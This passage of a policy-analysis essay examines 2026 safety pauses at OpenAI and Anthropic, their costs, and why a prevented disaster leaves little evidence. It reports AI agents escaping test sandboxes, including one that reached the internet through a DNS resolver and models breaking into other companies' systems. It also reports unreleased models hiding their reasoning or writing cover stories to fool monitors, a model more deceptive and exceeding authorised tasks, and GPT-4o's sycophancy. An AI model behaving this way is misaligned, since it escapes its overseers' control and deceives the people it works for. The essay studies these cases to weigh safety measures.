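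The growth in AI labour is more likely to have been part of the cause. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the ExploitGym experiments that began on 8 July, far more than its staff could watch. The outside investigators later had the same problem. They spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 very long transcripts, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, called such tools "super, super unreliable" (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*).

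Vaughan's account fits two parts of what happened. OpenAI had a good reason to leave safeguards off during tests, but it continued the practice as improving models made it more dangerous. Chan told reporters that other models inside labs also run without safeguards, and Anthropic has said that safeguards were off in the tests in which Claude models broke into three companies. The failure to pass on the warnings of May and June looks more like structural secrecy. The leaders who restarted the tests did not know about the message board, so they could not have grown used to it.

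### Safety staff who left

When safety researchers leave, they take unwritten knowledge with them. In May 2024 Jan Leike resigned as OpenAI's head of alignment and accused the company of putting "shiny products" ahead of safety (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Sam Altman agreed with him that the company had a lot more to do. The same month, technology analyst Daniel Newman attributed OpenAI's troubles to a culture created by "super-hyper-growth" (Fortune, 2024).

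Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that the number of people working on AGI safety there had fallen from about 30 to about 16 by August. He suspected that many of them shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI but not ready for it. He also described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research on AGI's risks, and a growing role for the communications and lobbying teams in deciding what was appropriate. OpenAI did not comment. If he is right, some of the safety work that French-Owen saw going unpublished stayed private because of its content rather than because staff were too busy to publish it.

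The departures continued in 2026. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) counted at least four senior people who left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within one week in February. One was Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who warned in a resignation letter that "the world is in peril". The letter's concerns were much broader than Anthropic's working practices, so the letter is weak evidence about the effects of growth there.

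In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and divided the work among other teams. OpenAI denied this, and a spokesperson told TNW that the team still existed and that its research leaders all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026).

In an essay for The Atlantic that autumn, Robinson criticized OpenAI's practice of releasing a model, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards. He wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures were getting bigger as models became more capable. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures.

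A few days before, OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. The third, Jasmine Wang, said she was told it was for accessing an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff never acted on her request to remove it.

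OpenAI told Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct in how the three handled information, and did not link the firings to METR or the incident. It has also denied punishing them for speaking out about safety (NPR, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). Since OpenAI has not published its specific reasons, outsiders can't tell which account is right. Either way, it lost two people who knew the investigation well. The three also wrote that the firings had made colleagues afraid to speak up, which is a serious problem for a company that failed to pass on a warning in May.

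A list of resignations can mislead because journalists report on the people who leave, not the ones who stay. French-Owen attributed about 70% of departures among OpenAI's leaders to how much their jobs had changed. Altman gave a different reason for the loss of safety researchers. He told The New Yorker that his "vibes" didn't fit much of traditional AI safety, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*.

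Departure rates are more informative than individual stories. If about 30% of some 3,000 employees had been at OpenAI longer than French-Owen, then roughly 900 of the 1,000 or so who were there when he arrived had stayed through the following year. Kokotajlo's figures imply that nearly half of the AGI safety staff left in a shorter time. The numbers are approximate and cover different periods, but the gap is too wide for ordinary turnover to explain convincingly. It suggests a disagreement over priorities, which slower hiring would not have resolved.

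## What the pauses and delays of 2026 cost

OpenAI and Anthropic slowed their work or held back a model at least seven times between April and November 2026. Before then, people debating how much labs lose by being cautious had to rely mostly on formal models and company promises. Neither company has fully quantified its losses from any of these decisions, but the details they have disclosed allow some rough estimates.

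| Lab and date | Trigger | What stopped | How long | A rival's release around that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws | General release | Mythos was still limited to selected companies in August | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| OpenAI, late July | The Hugging Face breach | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks, with the largest planned run on hold for longer | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
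| Anthropic, summer | Claude's unauthorised actions in cybersecurity tests | Higher-risk reinforcement learning and some cybersecurity tests | Several weeks | GPT-6 Astra |
| OpenAI, August | Tests could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra | Work on Astra that fell short of new security rules | 27 days from announcement to release | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
| OpenAI, September | An agent reached the internet without permission | Training and running its most capable models | 11 days | Claude Opus 5.5 |
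| OpenAI, September | GPT-6.1 Astra did poorly in alignment tests | The release planned for October | GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November instead | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| Anthropic, November | No incident, according to Amodei | Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks, until January | GPT-6.2 Astra |

### Incidents, test results and one precaution

Three of the seven slowdowns followed incidents. Right after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models on research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then checked each kind of work before restarting it, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Forlini, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for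 two weeks*, 2026). But in its own post, OpenAI names the breach as one of two developments that made the work more urgent, and the order of events suggests a reaction.

Anthropic's summer pause was also reactive. After Claude took unauthorized actions, the company halted its riskier reinforcement learning while it built real-time monitoring and made its test environments harder to escape, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It had resumed most of this training by 1 September. Roon, a commentator widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, welcomed both companies' pauses but asked them to act "proactively" next time, Nolan reported.

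OpenAI's next pause was reactive too. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to have no internet access found it could reach a DNS resolver, a service that translates web addresses into the numerical addresses computers use. The agent sent queries through it to a public chatbot. OpenAI had announced stronger controls only a month earlier, and Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, concluded that they were insufficient. The first pause had given OpenAI time to fix the weaknesses it knew about, but this weakness remained. This time the company said it would resume only after confirming the fix and running more simulated attacks. This kind of condition is more useful than a fixed number of days because work can't restart merely when the time is up.

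Test results prompted three other decisions before the models involved had caused any known harm. OpenAI announced the Astra slowdown in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), one day after reaching its conclusion about the model's hacking ability. Its safety framework required the slowdown. The test and this written rule led to changes within a month. By the time of the release, OpenAI had encrypted saved copies of the model, isolated it more strictly and introduced an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before staff can use it.

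Only Anthropic's pretraining delay had no such trigger. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic wanted better security for its model weights and better alignment before training the next generation. He adds that the company was not responding to an incident or a credible concern that one had occurred. That makes the delay the most proactive decision of the year, although it followed months of Claude and rival models breaking into other organisations' systems. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic may extend the delay.

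### Delays that safety doesn't fully explain

A lab can postpone a model because it is unsafe, because it isn't very good or because there aren't enough chips to run it. Only the first kind of delay counts as time lost to safety, but companies have an obvious reason to attribute the others to safety too.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is hard to classify. Reuters reported the decision on 28 September, citing The Wall Street Journal. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised. These are safety problems, but customers would also think an agent that lies and exceeds its instructions is a bad product, so OpenAI might have shelved the model even if it cared only about sales.

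The case for a safety motive is stronger for Mythos Preview. Anthropic kept it from general release on 7 April and offered early access to organisations that defend computer systems, according to gentic.news' *Anthropic Delays Mythos Preview, Offers Early Access to Defenders* (2026). MacRumors (2026) explained in August that access remained limited because the model could exploit the weaknesses it found, so poor performance can't have been the reason. However, limiting access also saves chips, so it may have cost Anthropic less than the sales it lost.

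A week after Astra's launch, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan because demand for the model was straining its computing capacity, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). The article calls this and the talk of a safety slowdown a "double-pause", but the subscription pause doesn't belong in an estimate of the safety tax because it had nothing to do with safety.

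### What the safeguards cost to run

OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but didn't quantify either. Sam Altman said that shifting the company's focus to safety would have a cost but would be worth it, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026).

Experts told Fortune that OpenAI probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing to investigate the Hugging Face breach. The higher figure equals about four hours of the company's average spending in 2025. Engineers' time and delayed research must have cost far more. OpenAI's products stayed on sale during the two weeks, so it kept its existing revenue.

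The most useful number is OpenAI's estimate that its monitors use about 20% as much computing power as the inference they check. Inference means running a model, as opposed to changing it through training. Every reinforcement learning run includes inference, because the model has to attempt a task before it can be rewarded.

Suppose a lab has 120 chips, all running models. If it adds monitors at this rate without buying more chips, 100 will run the models and 20 will check them, so the lab gets a sixth less work done. A ten-week reinforcement learning run would take twelve weeks if it consisted entirely of monitored inference, or eleven if monitored inference made up half of the computing. The two-week delay would be as long as OpenAI's entire pause, and it would recur on every later run. A lab with spare chips could avoid the delay by paying for the extra computing instead.

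OpenAI says the overhead varies a lot between types of work. It tries to limit this overhead by checking in stages. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to AI investigators that use more compute to examine the model's actions and reasoning. The investigators therefore examine only a small part of what the models do.

Filters against misuse suggest that this kind of burden can fall quickly. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested filters that Anthropic had built to block help with chemical weapons and similar dangers. The filters added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and made it refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary users' requests. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) described a staged version that needed a fortieth of the computing of a simpler filter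 that also read whole exchanges, and refused 0.05% of ordinary requests. The improvement is large, but the 23.7% can't simply be divided by 40 because the two papers measure savings from different starting points.

These filters screen customers' conversations for a fairly narrow range of forbidden subjects. OpenAI's monitors have to detect an agent doing something nobody anticipated in the middle of a long task, so their cost may not fall as fast.

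Labs have also given up staff time. Anthropic began moving product engineers to security in April. It later gave pretraining researchers security and safeguard work too, and its product teams paused new features, Axios reported. Each reassigned team had to meet security goals before its members could return to their old jobs. In November the company moved more than 100 technical staff from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to safety projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). The November move probably set back model development more per person moved than the earlier ones, because those teams make the next model more capable.

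Anthropic's pretraining delay could waste at most roughly $2.2 billion in computing. The company spent $9.7 billion on computing for future models in the first half of 2026, or about $370 million a week, which comes to $2.2 billion over six weeks. It would lose that much only if every chip it used for development sat idle, and it can use those chips for alignment experiments or other research instead.

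### Six weeks out of a three-month lead

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a lab has a three-month lead, or about 13 weeks, a six-week delay would use up 46% of it and leave seven weeks, assuming that the delay postpones the finished model by the full six weeks and the rival doesn't slow down. A second delay of the same length would leave the lab about one week ahead, and a third would put it five weeks behind. A single delay would use up about 70% of a two-month lead.

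American companies' lead over China leaves more room for delay. Amodei says they are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay is 23% of a six-month lead and less than 12% of a twelve-month lead.

Anthropic's best released model was level with OpenAI's in October, not three months ahead, so a six-week delay could put Anthropic six weeks behind if OpenAI continued at full speed. But OpenAI paused training twice, for a total of 25 days, which would reduce the gap to 17 days. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post similarly said that OpenAI had lost about as much time to safety problems that autumn as Anthropic.

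The subtraction is crude because OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning while Anthropic postponed pretraining, and because it leaves out Anthropic's summer pause and the run that OpenAI kept on hold. Still, it suggests that much of the competitive disadvantage of a delay disappears when a rival slows down too, even without an agreement between the two companies.

Lifland estimated that the six-week delay would set back the full automation of AI research by only two or three days. The arithmetic above concerns when one model arrives, while Lifland's estimate concerns how fast the whole lab moves towards automated research. A lab could therefore lose part of its lead without giving the world much more time to prepare.

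Other critics care less about how long the pauses last than about what the labs do during them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, called the summer pauses a good first step. But he told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing. The escape on 20 September, less than three weeks later, supports that criticism. Mowshowitz considers even the standard Anthropic is aiming for "woefully inadequate", and notes that the company accepts short-term setbacks to do the right thing in some cases but not others.

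Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, was more positive about OpenAI's August pause. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Toner says that pacing means giving a lab "enough time" to meet a reasonable safety standard, however long that takes. By this test, whether six weeks is enough depends on whether Anthropic's security and alignment meet the higher standard in January. Outsiders can't apply the test yet because they don't know what the standard is.

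### Did the labs lose customers?

Withholding Mythos Preview did no visible damage to Anthropic's business. In April, the month of the decision, the company overtook OpenAI in business customers for the first time, and its revenue grew by about 150% from the first quarter to the second. It might have grown even faster if it had put Mythos on general sale, but at that rate of growth it could afford to forgo the extra revenue.

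OpenAI's August slowdown seems to have done little harm either. When OpenAI released Astra, it said the model surpassed Anthropic's most advanced ones, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026), and within a week demand exceeded what the company could serve. In October OpenAI was still tied for first place on Epoch's index. Google had moved closer to the front by then, but there is no evidence that the pauses were the reason.

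Customers who bought Astra in September might also have paid for it in August. If the model raised OpenAI's annualised revenue of $70 billion by 10%, a figure chosen only for illustration, 27 days without that increase would cost the company about $520 million. The true loss was probably smaller than this method implies, because OpenAI would have had the same chip shortage in August and would have spent some of the time on testing anyway.

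A pause may also help a company keep its staff. Andrew Freedman, head of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. The company had recently lost its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, and other senior people who had worked on safety and ethics. Nobody can count the resignations a pause prevented, but replacing such people would take longer than two weeks.

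Anthropic's pretraining delay is too recent to judge. The company could easily afford it. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Anthropic had raised $81 billion in the largest stock market flotation on record, completed eleven days before Amodei announced the delay. Its existing models remain on sale, so any loss of customers would come months later, if a rival's next model arrived first.

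Anthropic has lost out through caution before. Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that the company had held back the first version of Claude for about six months, partly to avoid starting a race. OpenAI then released ChatGPT and took the opportunity. Amodei thinks the delay had "real commercial consequences" but also set the company's culture. It was about four times as long as the delay in November, and it came when almost nobody had yet chosen a chatbot. The cases of 2026 show that established labs can survive delays of a few weeks, but they are much weaker evidence that a lab can survive a six-month delay, or that a new company with no customers can survive a shorter one.

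### Pauses that nobody outside could check

Outsiders had to take the companies' word for all of the training pauses. OpenAI announced its two-week pause on 18 August, after the pause had ended. Anthropic disclosed its summer pause on 1 September, after most of the work had resumed. A rival that might have slowed down at the same time would have learned about either pause too late.

Anthropic's public statements were also confusing. On 14 August it said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Its pause on higher-risk training was probably still in force then, since it began after the July incidents and lasted several weeks. The statement can still be true, because the pause covered only some training environments. But anyone who read only that statement would have thought Anthropic was carrying on as normal while OpenAI stopped.

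A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked how anyone could know that the November delay was genuine. Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one generation of models and planned to spend the next six weeks on post-training anyway. Another reader replied that a fake delay would probably prompt an employee to speak out. That is plausible, since staff at both companies have talked to journalists about much more sensitive matters, but the employee would have to know the original schedule and be willing to risk their job.

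Outsiders can catch an agent misbehaving more easily than they can confirm a pause. Kahn reported that the research firm Transluce AI had found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. An attack can leave traces on other people's computers. A training run that never starts leaves no such traces, so to confirm a pause someone would have to see what the lab's chips were doing and compare it with what the lab had planned. Amodei says that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who could do this if the company showed them its schedule.

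### Models that staff don't want to release

A safety delay could also become permanent. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies, who said the strongest unreleased models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. The most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning entirely or wrote a "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. OpenAI's new monitors rely partly on that written reasoning, so a model that learned to fake it would make them less useful.

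The sources differ on whether researchers can solve these problems. Several employees said executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, and researchers feared that executives would put profit first.

Two dozen anonymous sources can't show how common these views are at companies with thousands of employees, and worried people are more likely than their colleagues to call a journalist. But some senior people have said similar things publicly. Altman said in August that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", and Anthropic's alignment lead wrote in September that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe.

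One proposal is for labs to keep their best models in-house and sell only narrower products based on them. A lab that did this would lose sales, but its research might not slow at all. Models can do valuable work before release, as when an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and they can also help build their successors.

Keeping a model private prevents customers from misusing it, but does much less to reduce the danger that the model will act against its developer's wishes. Unreleased models were involved in the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. OpenAI's spokesperson said that its new safety requirements could slow releases. If either company decided that a whole generation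 of models was too dangerous to sell, it would lose far more than anything it gave up in 2026. Anthropic, for example, would still have to pay for much of the $475 billion in cloud computing it has ordered.

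## Why a prevented disaster leaves so little evidence

Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model partly to protect its model weights better. Suppose the extra six weeks of work prevent a theft that would otherwise have happened in 2027. Anthropic will see only a six-week delay and no theft, which is also what it would see if no thief had ever tried.

A lab's precaution averts a disaster if the disaster would have happened without it. Nobody can observe that counterfactual, because the lab did take the precaution. If a lab takes a precaution in 2027 and the year passes without a disaster, the precaution may have worked, there may have been no danger, or the precaution may have been useless and the lab lucky.

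Medical researchers get around this problem by comparing thousands of patients who had a treatment with thousands who did not. The same method would work for AI disasters with enough labs and years to compare, but when an event is rare, the number needed is very large.

### What ten quiet years can show

If an event has probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance that it never happens is (1 − p)ⁿ. When no events have occurred, statisticians often set the 95% upper bound on p at the value that makes this chance 5%, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. Since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the upper bound is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

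Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) used the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to warn fellow surgeons about claims that keyhole surgery was safe. None of the published series of operations they examined reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. Yet the upper bound on that risk was 0.4% in one series and 12% in another, because the second had far fewer patients.

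Suppose, for illustration, that a lab has a 2% chance of causing a disaster each year, and that a precaution halves this to 1%. After ten years without a disaster, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 30% on the yearly risk, and the exact calculation gives 26%. The lab would need about 150 years without a disaster to bring the bound down to 2%, and about 300 to bring it down to 1%.

The bound is a worst case and a poor basis for a budget. If a disaster would cost $100 billion, a board that treated 30% as the actual annual risk would expect to lose $30 billion a year and would approve almost any precaution. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that this kind of caution can backfire, and recommends using all the available information about a risk instead.

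In *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, Quigley, Revie and Dawson propose 2/(5n) as a best estimate of an event's probability when it has not occurred in n trials. After ten years without an event, this gives 4% a year. They apply the formula to a hospital that changes its treatment of sepsis and then sees no preventable deaths among 50 patients. Their estimate is 0.8%, below the national rate of 1%, which they take to suggest an improvement. But at a rate of 1%, there would be no preventable deaths among 50 patients about 60% of the time, so the evidence of improvement is very weak.

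A better way to judge the lab's precaution is to compare how well each explanation predicts the quiet record:

| Explanation | Yearly chance of disaster | Chance of 10 quiet years | Chance of 295 quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|
| There was never any danger | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| The precaution halves a real danger | 1% | 90% | 5% |
| The precaution does nothing about a real danger | 2% | 82% | 0.3% |

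If the precaution works, ten quiet years are only 1.1 times as likely as they would be if it did nothing. Someone who first thought the two explanations equally likely should now put the chance that the precaution works at about 53%. Each further quiet year multiplies this likelihood ratio of 1.1 by 0.99/0.98, or about 1.01. Reaching a ratio of 20 therefore takes about 295 quiet lab-years in total, which is almost a century for three leading labs.

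Even if the precaution works, there is only a 5% chance that all of those 295 years would be quiet. If they were, they would favour the top row of the table over the middle one by about 19 to 1. So a record long enough to show that the precaution was better than nothing would also be strong evidence that it was unnecessary.

### A precaution can be worth buying without proof

A precaution that cuts the annual risk of a $100 billion disaster from 2% to 1% reduces the expected loss from $2 billion a year to $1 billion. If it costs $300 million a year, it is well worth buying. Yet after a decade without a disaster, there is only about a 10% chance that the precaution prevented one.

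A precaution's benefit can be large even when the evidence that it worked is weak. Preventing a $1 trillion disaster saves ten times as much as preventing a $100 billion one, but the likelihood ratio after ten years without a disaster is 1.1 in both cases.

But the calculation depends on the two risks, which a lab cannot learn from quiet years. If the precaution lowers the risk only from 2% to 1.9%, it saves $100 million a year, and the lab is wasting $200 million. The chance of a quiet decade would be 83% instead of 90%, a difference nobody could detect. The lab has to estimate the precaution's effect from other evidence, such as near misses and direct tests of it.

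### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

Engineers faced this problem long before AI labs did. American guidance for airliners calls for less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. The certification guidelines for aircraft software set no equivalent limit, because no available method could show with enough confidence that a program met one.

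*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why a record without failures is weak evidence that a system will remain free of them. Suppose a program has run for T hours without failing, and the observer knows nothing else about it. Under the paper's assumptions, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is T/(T + t), which is one half when t equals T. A thousand hours without failure therefore give only even odds of a thousand more, and even odds of a billion hours without failure would require a test lasting a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

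An observer with good reasons to trust the program can start out more confident, but the final confidence then comes almost entirely from those reasons. If engineers test for only a thousand hours and want even odds of a million hours without failure, they essentially have to believe in those odds before testing begins.

Fixing faults as they appear improves reliability less and less, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up early and the rare ones remain. In one military command-and-control system, the total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

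A developer's good record is also weaker evidence than it seems. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer who starts with no opinion and sees n projects all succeed should give the next one an (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of success. After ten safe releases, that chance is 11/12, so the eleventh still has about an 8% chance of failing. Even this estimate assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and software engineers had no accepted way to measure resemblance.

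Researchers can compare self-driving cars with a huge body of data on human drivers. In the United States, 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven in 2013. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were at least as safe as human drivers. This again follows from the rule of three. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

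Showing that the cars were 20% safer than people would take about 11 billion miles of driving, or 500 years. This estimate is much higher because the test would allow for some deaths and have to detect a small difference. Human driving also keeps changing (the death rate was 1.73 in 1994), so the human death rate used for comparison would change during the test.

Kalra and Paddock's formula also applies to the lab's precaution. Showing that the precaution had halved the risk, with the same confidence and allowing for some disasters, would take roughly 620 lab-years. About six disasters would happen in that time even if it did halve the risk. The formula is imprecise with so few events, but no reasonable correction would make the experiment acceptable.

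Littlewood and Strigini's most practical suggestion is to design systems so that nobody has to prove such extreme reliability. Draft British guidelines for nuclear plants, for example, told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Any further protection a plant needed had to come from separate safety mechanisms.

### Why AI is harder than the example

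The example uses the same risk for every year, but frontier labs replace their models every few months, and the new ones can do more harm. Suppose the risk starts at 0.1% and doubles each year. The lab has a 97% chance of getting through the first five years without a disaster, but the risk in the sixth year is 3.2%, more than in the first five years combined. The five-year record would mostly cover models that were too weak to cause a disaster.

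A lab could get many more trials by counting tasks instead of years. If an agent completes 300,000 test tasks without a serious failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of one in 100,000 on the failure rate. But if customers give it a billion tasks, there could be 10,000 serious failures. The bound also applies only if the tests resemble real use, and Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from it.

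Researchers also can't count each lab as an independent trial. The labs use similar training methods and much of the same outside software, and in the summer of 2026 models from four companies broke out of tests into other organisations' systems. If three labs share a weakness, a year without a disaster at all three may be closer to one trial than to three. In the extreme case, where the labs share every weakness, the 295 lab-years would take 295 calendar years.

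Littlewood and Strigini describe a similar problem with backup software. Companies sometimes have separate teams write several versions of a program, hoping that the versions won't fail together. In experiments this improved reliability, but by much less than if the versions had failed independently, partly because inputs that are hard for one version tend to be hard for the others. A lab that uses one AI model to monitor another should expect some of the same problem.

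Precautions also overlap. If Astra causes no disaster, its record won't show which of OpenAI's new safeguards mattered, or whether another lab prevented one by keeping a dangerous technique private.

After an incident with safety-critical software, it is more conservative to keep the failure in the record and assume that the fix changed nothing. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a result by Littlewood and Wright that favours this approach over starting a new count of days without incident after the fix, as a lab may be tempted to do. The escape of an OpenAI agent in September, after the company's repairs that summer, supports the stricter approach.

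### Y2K and the countries that did little

The best-known example in computing of a feared disaster that didn't happen is the arrival of the year 2000. Many older programs stored years as two digits, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. Governments and companies feared that banks, power grids and air traffic control would fail at the same time, and spent heavily on repairs, including about $100 billion in the United States alone. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

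The U.S. Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem judged in *Y2K Aftermath*, published two months later, that the threat had been real and the spending necessary. Martyn Thomas, who worked on the repairs at Britain's air traffic control service, also thinks the outcome would have been much worse without the "heroics" of some of the people involved (Computer Conservation Society, 2018).

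The economist John Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, argues that most of the money spent on Y2K preparations was wasted. His best evidence is that those who did little to prepare still had few problems. Italy started late and worked only on critical systems, while much of Eastern Europe and many small businesses did almost nothing. Quiggin also notes that many organisations, some of them badly prepared, began their 2000 financial year during 1999 without any serious failures.

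In defence of the repairs, The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* points out that software companies distributed their fixes worldwide, which protected people who had made no effort themselves. The Senate committee adds that countries that started late could learn from those ahead of them, and may have done more in the last two months of 1999 than anyone realised. Quiggin replies that if copying other countries' work was enough, Australia could have done the same instead of spending an estimated A$12 billion.

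Quiggin's argument about the total is stronger, because the two sides made different predictions. Many officials expected trouble in countries that had not prepared, and some governments warned their citizens against travelling there. Quiggin and other sceptics expected little trouble anywhere. The Senate committee itself found the lack of disruption abroad "somewhat surprising". Both views could explain a quiet New Year in the United States, but the sceptics' view explained much better why Italy, which had prepared less, had one too.

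This doesn't show that the repairs were useless, because programmers found and fixed faults that would have produced wrong results. Quiggin accepts that critical systems needed vigorous work, but he objects to treating everything else the same way, down to microwave ovens, when owners could have waited to see what broke. The main dispute is therefore about how much to spend, which nobody seriously evaluated afterwards. The Senate committee thought the full extent of the problems would probably never be known, since organisations had no incentive to report faults they had already fixed. In *Y2K*, a post written 25 years later, Quiggin says hardly anyone has changed their mind.

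AI researchers have much less to compare. Y2K tested thousands of organisations on the same night, and the most alarming forecasts implied that many unprepared ones would fail. A handful of labs with a yearly risk of 1% or 2% provide no such test. Even a lab that skips the precaution in the example has an 82% chance of a decade without a disaster.

### GPT-2 and the price of a false alarm

If nobody can see the benefits of prevention, a lab could use them to justify any expense or frightening announcement. It could say after a quiet year that its precautions had worked, and after a disaster that it should have spent more. Quiggin makes this complaint about Y2K, when the people who had recommended the repairs could take credit for the calm whatever its cause.

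Critics of AI companies often cite GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. The model could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of plausible text. OpenAI feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam, so it published only a small version at first and released larger ones in stages. When OpenAI released the full model in November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

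The delay may have given people time to prepare, the model may have been too weak to do much harm, or some misuse may have gone unnoticed. The nine months of staged release cannot settle the matter. The period afterward is more informative, because from November anyone could use the full model, and no widespread harm traceable to it appeared. As with Italy in 2000, the feared result did not happen even without the precaution. This suggests that the more alarming predictions about GPT-2 were wrong.

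Caution was still reasonable. OpenAI did not know in February how people would use the model, it described the staged release as an experiment, and it gave up little by waiting because it was not selling GPT-2. The greater harm was probably to the credibility of later warnings. Someone who remembers GPT-2 as the model that was "too dangerous to release" has reason to doubt the next such announcement.

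Anthropic's warning about Claude Mythos Preview was easier to check because the organisations with early access could test whether the software flaws the model found were real, without waiting to see if a disaster happened.

The objection is right that a quiet record justifies nothing by itself. But that doesn't justify every expense, because a precaution's expected benefit still has to exceed its cost. In the running example, a precaution that costs $5 billion a year is a bad purchase even if it works exactly as promised. Anthropic's six-week delay had a maximum computing cost of $2.2 billion. At that cost, and ignoring lost sales, it would break even if it cut the chance of a $100 billion disaster by 2.2 percentage points, though a sceptic can dispute each of those numbers.

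A lab can make the dispute more productive by stating in advance what evidence would change its mind. The Y2K repairs produced evidence that should have changed minds. In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters expected 2–3% of the chips built into machinery and other equipment to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, test results pointed to 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. There was no longer a good case for replacing those chips before the New Year, whatever the case for repairing old banking software.

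The same standard applies to claims that speed did no harm. The absence of a catastrophe after OpenAI's single week of tests on GPT-4o is weak evidence that a week was enough, because in the example even a lab that takes no precautions gets through a given year safely 98% of the time.

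## Why boards, investors and voters reward visible gains over prevention

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The company's measurements had looked good, but some of its expert testers had felt that something was slightly wrong. Three days after finishing the rollout, OpenAI began to withdraw the update because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

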